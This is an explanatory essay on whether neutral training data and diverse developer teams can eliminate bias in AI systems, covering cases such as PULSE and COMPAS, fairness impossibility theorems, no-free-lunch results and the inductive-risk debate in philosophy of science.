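# Must training data and developer teams be neutral to avoid bias in AI systems?

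## What neutral data and neutral teams mean, and where the demand for them came from

Employers, hospitals, courts and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to rank applicants, allocate care, predict reoffending and recognise faces, and some of these systems serve certain groups worse than others. A common explanation is that the systems take on the biases of the data they learn from and of the people who build them. The usual remedy is therefore to collect data that represents everybody and hire a more diverse team in order to remove the bias. Both the explanation and the remedy rely on the idea of being "neutral", which in its simplest sense means favouring no group, viewpoint or value. But an organisation can have representative data, a diverse team or neutrality without having the other two.

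### How a model learns, and how to count its mistakes

Most of the systems in dispute are machine-learning models, which learn from examples instead of following decision rules written by hand. A developer collects examples, labels each with the right answer, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers come close to the labels. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical set-up, in which an image-recognition network trained on photographs of celebrities, labelled as having blond or not blond hair, 256 at a time for 10,000 steps. Each step adjusted the weights to reduce the average error. Mistakes in the labels pass into the model because training rewards only agreement with the labels. Rare kinds of example have little effect on training because they contribute little to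 the average error.

To see how errors can fall unevenly, suppose an employer trains a model to pick applicants who would do a job well, and later learns whether each applicant would have done so. The counts below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Would do the job well | 100 | 30 |
| Of these, rejected by the model | 20 | 12 |
| Would not do the job well | 100 | 70 |
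| Of these, recommended by the model | 20 | 7 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, which here is being good at the job. The false negative rate is the share of good applicants whom the model misses, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it recommends. A group gap is the difference or ratio between two groups' error rates or outcomes under the same system. Here the model rejects 40% of good applicants from group B and 20% of those from group A, so the gap is 20 percentage points, or a ratio of two to one. This gap doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which is 80% for group A and 81% for group B.

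The hair-colour model had the same problem on a larger scale. It classified 94.7% of test photographs correctly, but failed to identify 63% of the blond men as blond, compared with 19% of the blond women. Blond women made up 14% of the training photographs and blond men 0.85%.

### Statistical bias and social bias

In statistics, bias means systematic error, where measurements or predictions repeatedly miss in the same direction, but in ordinary speech it means unjust treatment. The definition of algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science covers both "unjust" and "inaccurate" outcomes, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from switching between these two meanings.

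A system can be statistically biased without treating anyone unjustly. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, give the example of a model trained on readings from badly calibrated sensors on factory machines. The model will predict maintenance needs wrongly, but no group of people suffers an injustice.

The reverse case, social bias without statistical bias, is more contentious. Varoquaux (2025), in *AI for health*, describes a model that learns from past salaries what to pay a given person. It may recommend less for women than for equally qualified men because it reproduces the pay record faithfully. Emory and Grossman would not accept this as an example, since they hold that all discriminatory bias is statistical. The disagreement is over what to compare the model's recommendations with. They need not have any systematic error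 relative to what firms actually paid, but they have a large one relative to what firms ought to have paid. The records don't show what firms ought to have paid, so somebody has to make a moral judgement about who deserves equal pay.

*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes a case that involves no prediction, which makes it harder to redescribe as an error. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned online pupils to virtual classrooms in alphabetical order. The boards then fell behind in hiring teachers, which left the classes at the end of the alphabet without one. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start. The surname initial acted as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another, in this case ethnicity. In United States census data, Stinson found surnames beginning with X, Y or Z among 6.8%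 of people identifying as Asian or Pacific Islander and 0.75% of those identifying as white. The rule mentioned no group and the list of names was correct, so the data contained no error to fix.

### The senses of "neutral"

People who ask for neutral data may be asking for any of the following:

- Representative data, in which each group's share matches its share of a stated target population, the people on whom the system is meant to be used.
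- Balanced data, in which every group has an equal share, whatever its share of the population.
- Labels free of prejudice. The fault to avoid here is label bias: systematic error in the recorded answers, or in the choice of what to record.
- An even spread of viewpoints, a demand that arises mainly for systems that learn from and produce text.
- Data free of value choices, so that nobody's opinion about what matters has shaped the collection. Geoffrey Bowker, in a remark that *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of machine-learning datasets, sets at the head of its section on design, called raw data "an oxymoron".

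These demands can conflict. If a group makes up a tenth of the target population, representative data gives it a tenth of the examples, while balanced data with two groups gives it half. Whether data is representative also depends on which population it is meant to represent. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection of more than 15,000 face images, was drawn from the news media of the early 2000s. Only 7% of its images show Black people, a figure cited in *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019). The collection may be a fair sample of the people who appeared in the news, but it is a poor sample of the people face-recognition cameras will record.

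The term "neutral team" is no more settled. It can mean a team with varied demographic backgrounds (the usual meaning of "team diversity"), a team with a balance of political views, or a team whose members have no stake in the result.

Amazon's experimental hiring tool shows how much these ideas differ. According to West and colleagues, who cite a 2018 Reuters report, the company trained a program to score CVs by comparing applicants with its past hires. The program marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and those of graduates of all-women's colleges. Engineers changed the program to treat these terms neutrally, but the company dropped it because it could not be sure the program wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

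If Amazon had balanced the records to include as many women as men, the labels would still have reflected the preferences of earlier managers. Replacing those labels with marks from an anonymous work test would have removed that source of prejudice, but women might still have been scarce in the data, and someone would have had to decide that the test measured the right thing. An even spread of viewpoints hardly applies to CVs. A team of engineers that was half women could have trained the same program on the same records. So could a politically balanced team, or outside contractors with no stake in who got the job, and those contractors might all have been men.

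### From face audits to the argument of June 2020

The demand for more varied data gained much of its force in 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades audit found that commercial face-analysis programs were far less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Companies then looked for more faces to add to their data. According to Prospect's *How to make better algorithms*, IBM built a dataset partly from Bollywood films, and Google allegedly sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards. Better data did make the models more accurate on darker faces, but companies can collect such data unfairly, as Google allegedly did.

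A year later, West and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute at New York University, extended the argument to the workforce. They reported that women were 18% of authors at leading AI conferences, 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. Black employees were 2.5% of Google's whole workforce and 4% of Facebook's and Microsoft's. Earlier discussion had mostly treated such figures separately from the faults in AI products. West and colleagues called the lack of diversity and the product faults "versions of the same problem", joined by a feedback loop, and concluded that neither could be fixed without fixing the other.

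West and colleagues based their case for the loop on a review of existing literature and on examples such as Amazon's. They did not compare what diverse and uniform teams build. At Amazon, a male workforce influenced the tool through the hiring records, and the example doesn't show whether having more women among the engineers would have led to a different tool. West and colleagues did not think varied staff would be enough. They also called for independent audits and for asking whether some systems should exist at all.

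The demands for neutral data and neutral teams came together in a public dispute in June 2020. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. It searches the faces an image generator can produce for one that, when shrunk, matches the blurred picture. Many different faces will match, so PULSE cannot recover the lost detail. On 20 June a Twitter user gave it a pixelated but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man.

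Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the generator had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that one cannot reduce harms to dataset bias, and that researchers from marginalised communities had long been telling their colleagues so. In the exchange that followed, collected by the online magazine The Gradient, LeCun denied having made that reduction and listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features (the aspects of the data that a model works from), the model's architecture, the objective it is trained to meet, and the way people deploy it. But he argued that data is the main cause because modern networks learn their own features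 from raw inputs, and that the most efficient remedy is to balance the data, in the sense used above, by equalising how often each category appears in training.

Critics attacked this narrower position too. Yoav Goldberg, who works on language processing, answered that some systems are biased regardless of data, that a wholly unbiased dataset is practically impossible, and that systems often amplify a small bias in what they learn from. Maxim Raginsky called LeCun's view a bold assertion that needed proof, because researchers explain everything else a model learns by the interaction of data, architecture and training method. Charles Isbell objected that blaming the data takes responsibility away from the designer. Last Week in AI reported that others pointed to the lack of diverse teams. By the end of the month, Synced (2020) had reported that LeCun had left Twitter.

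Stinson's analysis partly explains why LeCun and Isbell talked past each other. LeCun was mainly addressing where in a system a bias is located, while Isbell was asking who is responsible for it, and a correct answer to one question does not settle the other.

PULSE provides evidence for both sides of the dispute over where bias comes from. Its makers blamed racially unbalanced training data, and when they retrained it on a more diverse set, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*. The artist Mario Klingemann, however, kept the original generator and changed only the search, starting it from different random points. The same blurred photo of Obama then produced more non-white faces, according to the AI Incident Database. Although this is a demonstration on one photograph rather than a measurement, it shows that the generator's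 training data did not determine the result by itself.

### Hooker's reply

Hooker (2021) generalized the objection in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*. To correct bias by resampling or reweighting the data, a developer must know in advance which sensitive attributes will cause problems and have full labels for those attributes and every proxy. Developers rarely have either for large collections of images or text. Even when a developer labels and removes race or gender, a model can often reconstruct it from the remaining data. Some bias will therefore remain in the data, and how much harm it does depends on the model. Standard training aims at average accuracy, so when a design choice slightly reduces accuracy, the loss is liable to fall on rare kinds of example. Hooker's cases include techniques that add noise during training to protect privacy, which other researchers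 found reduced accuracy more on darker-skinned faces and on tweets in African-American English.

Hooker and colleagues tested this idea in the hair-colour experiment. They kept the data fixed and compressed the model by deleting 95% of its weights, as engineers do to fit a model onto a phone. Accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. These relative increases make the change look larger than it was. The men's rate went from 0.9% to about 1.4%, still well below the women's, so the gap between the sexes shrank slightly. The result for age was clearer. The rate for older faces rose from 3.2% to about 4.3% while the rate for young faces barely moved from 2.6%, so the gap nearly trebled. Contrary to the theory, the rate of missed blonds rose more for women than for men, even though blond men were much rarer. The experiment shows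 that a design choice can change which groups are most affected by errors even when the data stay the same, but it gives weaker support to the idea that the rarest group is always affected most.

Hooker worried that believing bias is purely a data problem lets the people who design models treat it as somebody else's job, but did not ask anyone to stop improving data.

### A strong claim and a weak one

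The slogan that AI needs neutral data and neutral developers can mean two things, one much stronger than the other. The strong claim is that a system is free of bias if and only if its data and developers are neutral. The weak claim is that better data and more varied teams reduce bias by some amount in some systems.

Hardly anyone in this history defended the strong form when pressed. LeCun disowned it within a day. Sarah Myers West, lead author of *Discriminating Systems*, told CNBC in a remark the AI Now Institute reproduces that algorithmic discrimination reflects wider social inequality and goes well beyond prejudiced engineers or skewed datasets. If the sense of "neutral" is clear, one sound counterexample defeats either half of the strong form. The Toronto classrooms already count against sufficiency when "neutral" means accurate records. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues,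 2026), a paper calling for a science of how training shapes models, raises another difficulty. Developers may want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as official employment figures do. Giving women that same share of the training pictures does not produce this result, and no current training method does.

Counterexamples of this sort do not refute the weak form, because it is a claim about degree. Testing it requires changing only the data, or only the team, and measuring the gap between groups before and after. The results may differ for data and teams. By 2020, developers of facial analysis software had begun to run such comparisons for data, but the case for diverse teams still rested largely on workforce statistics.

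## Mathematical results on whether a dataset or a model can be neutral

The strong claim that a system is unbiased if and only if its data and developers are neutral assumes that data and models can be neutral. Several mathematical results challenge this assumption, but each rules out only certain kinds of neutrality, and only under assumptions that people often leave out when they cite it.

### Learning needs a preference among rules

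A model is useful only if it can handle cases that were not in its training data, and the data alone cannot determine how it should handle them. Suppose an employer has records of past employees. Those with a degree had also passed a work test, and they all did well. The rest had neither, and they all did badly. The rules "hire people with degrees" and "hire people who passed the test" both fit these records perfectly. If someone applies who passed the test but has no degree, the employer would hire them under the second rule but not the first, and the records give no reason to prefer either rule.

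The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without bias cannot generalize beyond its training examples. He used "bias" to mean any reason to prefer one rule to another apart from its fit with those examples. Researchers now call this inductive bias. A learner without it has to keep every rule that fits the examples. For any new case, half of those rules answer yes and half answer no, so the learner has no basis for choosing an answer.

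In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which compare how different learning methods perform across all possible problems. The employer's case is small enough to check by hand. The records contain no applicants with only a degree and none with only a test pass, which leaves four possibilities for which of these two groups would do well.

| Who would do well | Degree rule gets right | Test rule gets right |
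|---|---|---|
| Only the applicants with just a degree | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Only the applicants with just a test pass | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Both kinds | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Neither kind | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Averaged over the four possibilities, each rule is right half the time, no better than tossing a coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, do a similar count for someone who guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 methods of guessing from the days before. Every method, even one that always bets against the pattern so far, is right on all three days in exactly one history and wrong on all three in exactly one other.

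These averages treat every possibility as equally likely. Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this amounts to assuming a random universe in which nobody can learn anything, because past examples carry no information about new ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, and add that Wolpert never justified the assumption. They defend a weaker result that does not need it: every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert writes that a method's performance depends on how well its built-in assumptions match the problems it is applied to.

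Other researchers have argued that some preferences match real problems very well. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argued for a universal preference for simple rules, which would succeed on any problem with some structure to find. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much of their structure, and that neural networks already tend towards rules that fit it. Both replies explain why learning works in practice by defending a particular preference, so neither describes a learner that favours no rule.

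An inductive bias is not unfair in itself. A preference for simple rules doesn't refer to any group, and the employer's choice between the two rules affects all groups alike if they have the same mix of qualifications. If the mix differs, the choice can be unfair. Suppose the test is what predicts good work, and people from one group more often pass it without a degree. The degree rule will then turn away more of that group's good applicants, and the employer can't detect this from its records because they contain nobody who passed the test without a degree.

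The employer could solve this problem by collecting records of people with only one of the two qualifications, so the argument is partly a case for better data. But each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of possible kinds of applicant, and the records soon fail to cover them all. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods need the developer to supply a set of candidate rules as well as data. The developer can be open about that choice and defend it.

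### Representative of whom, and in what respects

Representative data is a more modest goal than a learner without preferences, but statisticians have never settled on one meaning of "representative". In a series of articles in the late 1970s and early 1980s, William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found nine definitions in common use, according to *Statistics and language*. Chasalow and Levy (2021) mention several of them in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*: a typical case, a miniature of the population, a sample free of selective forces, coverage of the relevant variety, and mere "general acclaim" for the data.

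Some researchers use "representative" to mean balanced. Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, for example, call a dataset "user-representative" if each subgroup of users has an equal share. Epidemiologists disagree about the term. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (2025) reports that some require a simple random sample, some accept a sample that matches the population on key characteristics, and others ask only that the results apply to the population.

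Even if everyone agreed that each group's share of the data should match its share of the target population, somebody would still have to choose the population and the groups. Suppose a clinic trains a model to recognise skin disease from photographs of 1,000 patients, with these invented numbers:

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Darker skin | 180 | 20 | 200 |
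| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

In the clinic's city, 20% of people have darker skin, and half of each skin group is 50 or over. The dataset therefore matches the city on skin colour and on age. It doesn't match if the list of groups includes older people with darker skin, who make up 10% of the city but 2% of the photographs. If the clinic sells the model to a hospital in a city where half the population has darker skin, the same photographs don't match the population even on skin colour. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a study of skin-cancer detection, makes the general point that a perfect match with one population doesn't show how a model will perform in another.

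Lengthening the list of groups that a dataset must represent does not eventually make it representative in every respect. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give more than a million combinations, so a sample of 1,000 people leaves nearly all of them empty. Chasalow and Levy find the hope that a sample could fully match its population in the work of Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. Kiaer compared a sample and its population to a small barrel and a large one with the same contents.

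Since a complete match is impossible, someone has to decide which attributes matter, and their ideals can affect the decision. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd's 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The Lynds wanted a city as representative as possible of American life, but also one with few Black or foreign-born residents, and they left Black residents out of their results. Newspapers took the book as a description of the country.

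The period a dataset covers also matters. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit, and justified this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources. Activists answered that figures affected by slavery could not be used to predict the future of free people. They also argued that people had a right to equal terms whatever the figures showed, and more representative data could not have answered that objection.

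The right data also depends on the question. Varoquaux gives the example of comparing people who have spent two days in hospital with people who have not. The hospital patients will be in worse health because people go to hospital when they are already ill, but a careless analyst could conclude that hospitals are dangerous, even from a perfectly representative sample of the whole population.

None of this rules out representative data. Once a developer names a population and a list of groups, others can check each group's share of the data. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling instead of the sample. If statisticians know each person's chance of selection, they can correct for unequal chances. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) extends this idea to training sets. It shows that developers who select training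 examples from a stated population by a suitable random design can estimate without systematic error how accurately a model classifies the rest of that population.

Data can therefore be representative, but it cannot be neutral in the sense of being free of value choices, because people choose the population and the groups. A representative dataset also may not produce the most accurate model, and training experiments are needed to test whether it does.

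### The COMPAS dispute

Even if the developer has made all these choices well, people can still disagree about what it would mean for the finished model to treat groups equally. The best-known such disagreement concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending.

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), which compared the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. The program was about equally accurate for Black defendants (63%) and white defendants (59%), but it made different kinds of mistake. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28%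 of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied with a different measure, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people flagged as high risk who go on to reoffend. PPV was about the same for both races. Flores and colleagues found that COMPAS also satisfied a related property called calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same probability of reoffending in every group.

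Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' findings were compatible, and that one led to the other. For any group, the following equation holds:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, FPR is its false positive rate and FNR is its false negative rate. The equation follows from counting flags in a group of N people, of whom pN will reoffend. The system correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so the system wrongly flags (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR) × pN people. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

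Suppose the system has a PPV of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| People wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the system misses the same share of reoffenders in both. The groups differ only in their rate of reoffending, but a person who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

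In the Broward County data, Chouldechova found that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Combining these base rates with ProPublica's error rates gives positive predictive values (PPVs) of about 62% and 59%, which are close, as Northpointe had said. If COMPAS had a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 37% for both groups, its false positive rates would still be about 44% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants.

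The base rates are open to doubt. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data-processing mistake that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It changed the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. A deeper problem is that the records count arrests, and police may arrest people from one group more readily for the same behaviour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that arrest data shows different base rates for more and less heavily policed communities. Chouldechova's equation holds whatever the records count, so it cannot reveal label bias in them.

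### The general theorem and its exceptions

COMPAS was not the first such case. Researchers found similar conflicts between definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, as Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, recount. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

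- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that of the people given a score of 0.3, 30% have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

If the base rates differ between groups, only a perfect predictor can meet all three conditions. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If a is the average score of people with the outcome and b is the average score of people without it, then pa + (1 − p)b = p in each group. The other two conditions make a and b the same in both groups, so subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives a − b = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a is 1 and b is 0, which means every prediction is perfect.

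Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that whoever sets the scores already knows the true probability of the outcome for every combination of recorded characteristics. Larger or more representative datasets therefore cannot remove the conflict between fairness criteria unless they add information that makes prediction perfect. The theorem also applies to human judges, so courts could not avoid the conflict by giving up software.

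Equal base rates are the other exception, but developers cannot create them by editing the training data, because base rates are facts about the people the system is used on. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. Traditional measures then showed parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. Even where base rates are equal, the system that Kleinberg and colleagues show to meet all three conditions gives everybody the same score, so it cannot tell people apart.

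Smola and Smola go further and prove that if two groups differ in their recorded characteristics, no finite list of criteria is enough to certify a model as fair, because the model will always fail some other criterion. This holds even when the groups have equal base rates. However, their criteria include almost any comparison of group averages, even trivial ones, so a model can fail one without wronging anyone.

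A developer might try to make data neutral by removing group information, so that its features have the same distribution in both groups, overall and among people with the same outcome. Smola and Smola show that if the groups' base rates differ, such features cannot predict the outcome at all. They also show that removing only some of the group information can keep some predictive power, but the trade-off gets harsher as the difference in base rates grows.

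The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues covers outcomes that either happen or don't. For outcomes that vary by degree, such as income, the conflict sometimes disappears. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives an example in which two groups have different average outcomes and the predictions are imperfect, but the scores are calibrated and balanced in both groups.

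### Why some systems are still fairer than others

The theorems concern exact equality, but in practice a small difference may be acceptable. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, and a system has PPVs of 72.5% and 67.5% and false negative rates of 32.5% and 27.5% for them. By Chouldechova's equation, its false positive rates would be 25.6% and 23.3%, so the groups would differ by no more than five points on each measure. If the base rates were 50% and 20%, the same PPVs and false negative rates would give false positive rates of 25.6% and 8.7%.

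In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of error rates and PPVs, in steps of one percentage point, that satisfy the equation for various pairs of base rates. They found 3,640 combinations when they required exact equality between groups and 199,314 when they allowed differences of up to ten points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many solutions when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

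Bell and colleagues then looked for acceptable selections of people in five real datasets. For Ukrainian school-leavers' mathematics results, where the base rates were 40% in rural areas and 28% in urban ones, they found acceptable selections when choosing anywhere from 5% to 90% of pupils. They found none for the German exam, where the base rates were 27% and 9%. They also found none between the sexes for the Ukrainian exam, where the base rates were only 11% and 4%, which shows that even a small gap can be hard to accommodate when the outcome is rare.

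These searches used the pupils' true results to make the selections, so they prove that an acceptable selection exists, but a model that has to predict the results from other information might not find it. Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved that all three of their conditions can be approximately met only if the base rates are approximately equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The two findings are compatible, since base rates that differ by 10 or 15 points can count as approximately equal if the tolerance is generous enough.

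Even when the measures conflict, one system can be fairer than another. In the worked example with base rates of 50% and 20%, suppose a better model raises the PPV from 70% to 90% and cuts the false negative rate from 30% to 10% in both groups. The false positive rate then falls from 30% to 10% in the first group and from 7.5% to 2.5% in the second. The new model still can't equalise all the measures, but it makes fewer mistakes of each kind in both groups, and the gap in false positive rates shrinks from 22.5 points to 7.5.

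The new model wrongly flags a third as many people in each group, so it would be strange to call it no fairer, though a critic could point out that the ratio between the groups is still four to one. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), which proves further impossibility results, measures disparities as ratios for this kind of comparison. In the worked example, the ratio depends only on the base rates, so it would stay the same at any level of accuracy short of perfection.

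Elzayn and Goldin give a more general reason to think accuracy helps. They add up a system's calibration gap and its gaps in average scores, weighting each by how many people it affects and how much the groups overlap among those people. For yes-or-no outcomes, the total equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a number that depends on how differently the outcome is distributed between the groups, so a more accurate model has a smaller total. The result assumes that the scores are calibrated for the whole population. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel, so a small total does not prove that a system is fair.

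On the COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin found that giving models more features made them more accurate and reduced the total. Standard fairness corrections tended to shrink one gap while widening another, and they raised the total because they made the models less accurate.

When a developer cannot make a model any more accurate, someone has to choose which gap between groups to accept. Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise error rates, but two people with the same score may then get different decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* bases the choice on how the model is used. Equal false positive rates matter most for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that only leads to a further check, and calibration may matter most for a score that a doctor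 reads.

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue for using conflicting fairness measures together, because each expresses a view of fairness that some people hold. They see a similar conflict between definitions of political neutrality. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Her equation shows which combinations of error rates are possible, but choosing among them requires a moral argument.

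## Philosophical arguments for and against neutrality as an ideal

Choosing between fairness measures requires a moral judgement, but a defender of neutrality could answer that people make it only when deciding how to use a finished model. The model itself could still be neutral, meaning free of value choices. Philosophers have argued since the late 1940s about whether science can be neutral in this sense. Defenders of the "value-free ideal" accept that ethics may guide which problems scientists study and how they treat human subjects, but hold that ethical and political values should not influence which conclusions scientists draw from the evidence.

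### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave a short argument against this ideal:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
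4. Making value judgements is therefore part of a scientist's job.

Rudner compares a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We would want to be much surer that the drug was safe than that the buckles were sound, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. Even a scientist with no prejudices and no stake in the result would have to decide how sure to be.

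Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists take these risks long before they accept a final conclusion. In a 1978 study that regulators relied on heavily, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a pollutant, and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and reached three different tumour counts. In 1990 the seven pathologists had a new system of categories but still disagreed, so they settled the diagnoses by majority vote.

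A pathologist who treats every borderline slide as healthy risks making dioxin look too safe, which could lead to weak regulation and harm public health. Treating them all as cancerous risks imposing needless costs on industry. The paper industry had asked for the 1990 count, which led Maine to relax its regulation. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have fully solved the problem, because pathologists could see liver damage from the higher doses on the slides.

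Anyone who labels training data has to make similar decisions about borderline cases. A tumour detector trained on the 1990 labels would learn the results of the pathologists' votes as the right answers.

Douglas argues that values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but cannot count as evidence themselves. For example, a manufacturer's wish for dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is.

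### Setting a threshold

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson applies Rudner's argument to machine learning in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* A program that detects human shapes might be acceptable at 70% accuracy if it only switches on office lights, but a self-driving car needs near perfection. The developer cannot decide what accuracy is good enough without considering what happens when the program is wrong.

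The same is true of the threshold at which a system acts on a probability. Suppose a program estimates that a defendant has a probability p of reoffending, and a court must either detain or release them. Let W be the harm of detaining someone who would not have reoffended, and M the harm of releasing someone who does reoffend. The expected harm is (1 − p) × W if the court detains the defendant and p × M if it releases them. Detention therefore has the lower expected harm when p is greater than W / (W + M).

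If a court considers detaining someone who would not reoffend as bad as releasing someone who would, it should detain people whose probability of reoffending is above 50%. If it considers wrongful detention nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90%. Data on reoffending can improve the estimate of each person's probability, but cannot determine how bad one mistake is compared with the other. A developer who leaves the threshold at 50% is still making a value choice, since that treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

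Johnson sees the COMPAS dispute as a disagreement about inductive risk. People who want equal false positive rates worry especially about wrongly labelling Black defendants as dangerous. Johnson adds, citing Castro, that being Black is already a disadvantage in the American justice system, so the same mistake may harm a Black defendant more. Defenders of COMPAS also appeal to risk, arguing that judges would make more biased decisions without it.

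### Can scientists just report probabilities?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both the probability and let them decide, or make a separate decision for each use.

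Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, which could also be mistaken. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his account doesn't resemble ordinary science, since textbooks state the laws of electrodynamics without attaching probabilities to them.

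Jeffrey's proposal fits some AI systems fairly well. COMPAS gives a score, and its developer's guide leaves staff to interpret the score and plan what to do. Johnson suggests that a computer may also come closer than a human scientist to holding a probability without accepting any hypothesis. But many systems have to act. A self-driving car must either brake or keep going, and someone has to set the threshold for braking. For such systems, Jeffrey's argument is useful mainly as a reason to let each user set their own threshold, so that a hospital and an insurer, for instance, need not share one.

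Even a system that only reports probabilities depends on earlier choices that its users can't undo. Douglas argues that policymakers cannot weigh the risks scientists took while classifying data, because they never hear about them. Similarly, a judge can decide how to respond to a COMPAS score, but the score doesn't show what it would have been if the developers had used a different record of reoffending.

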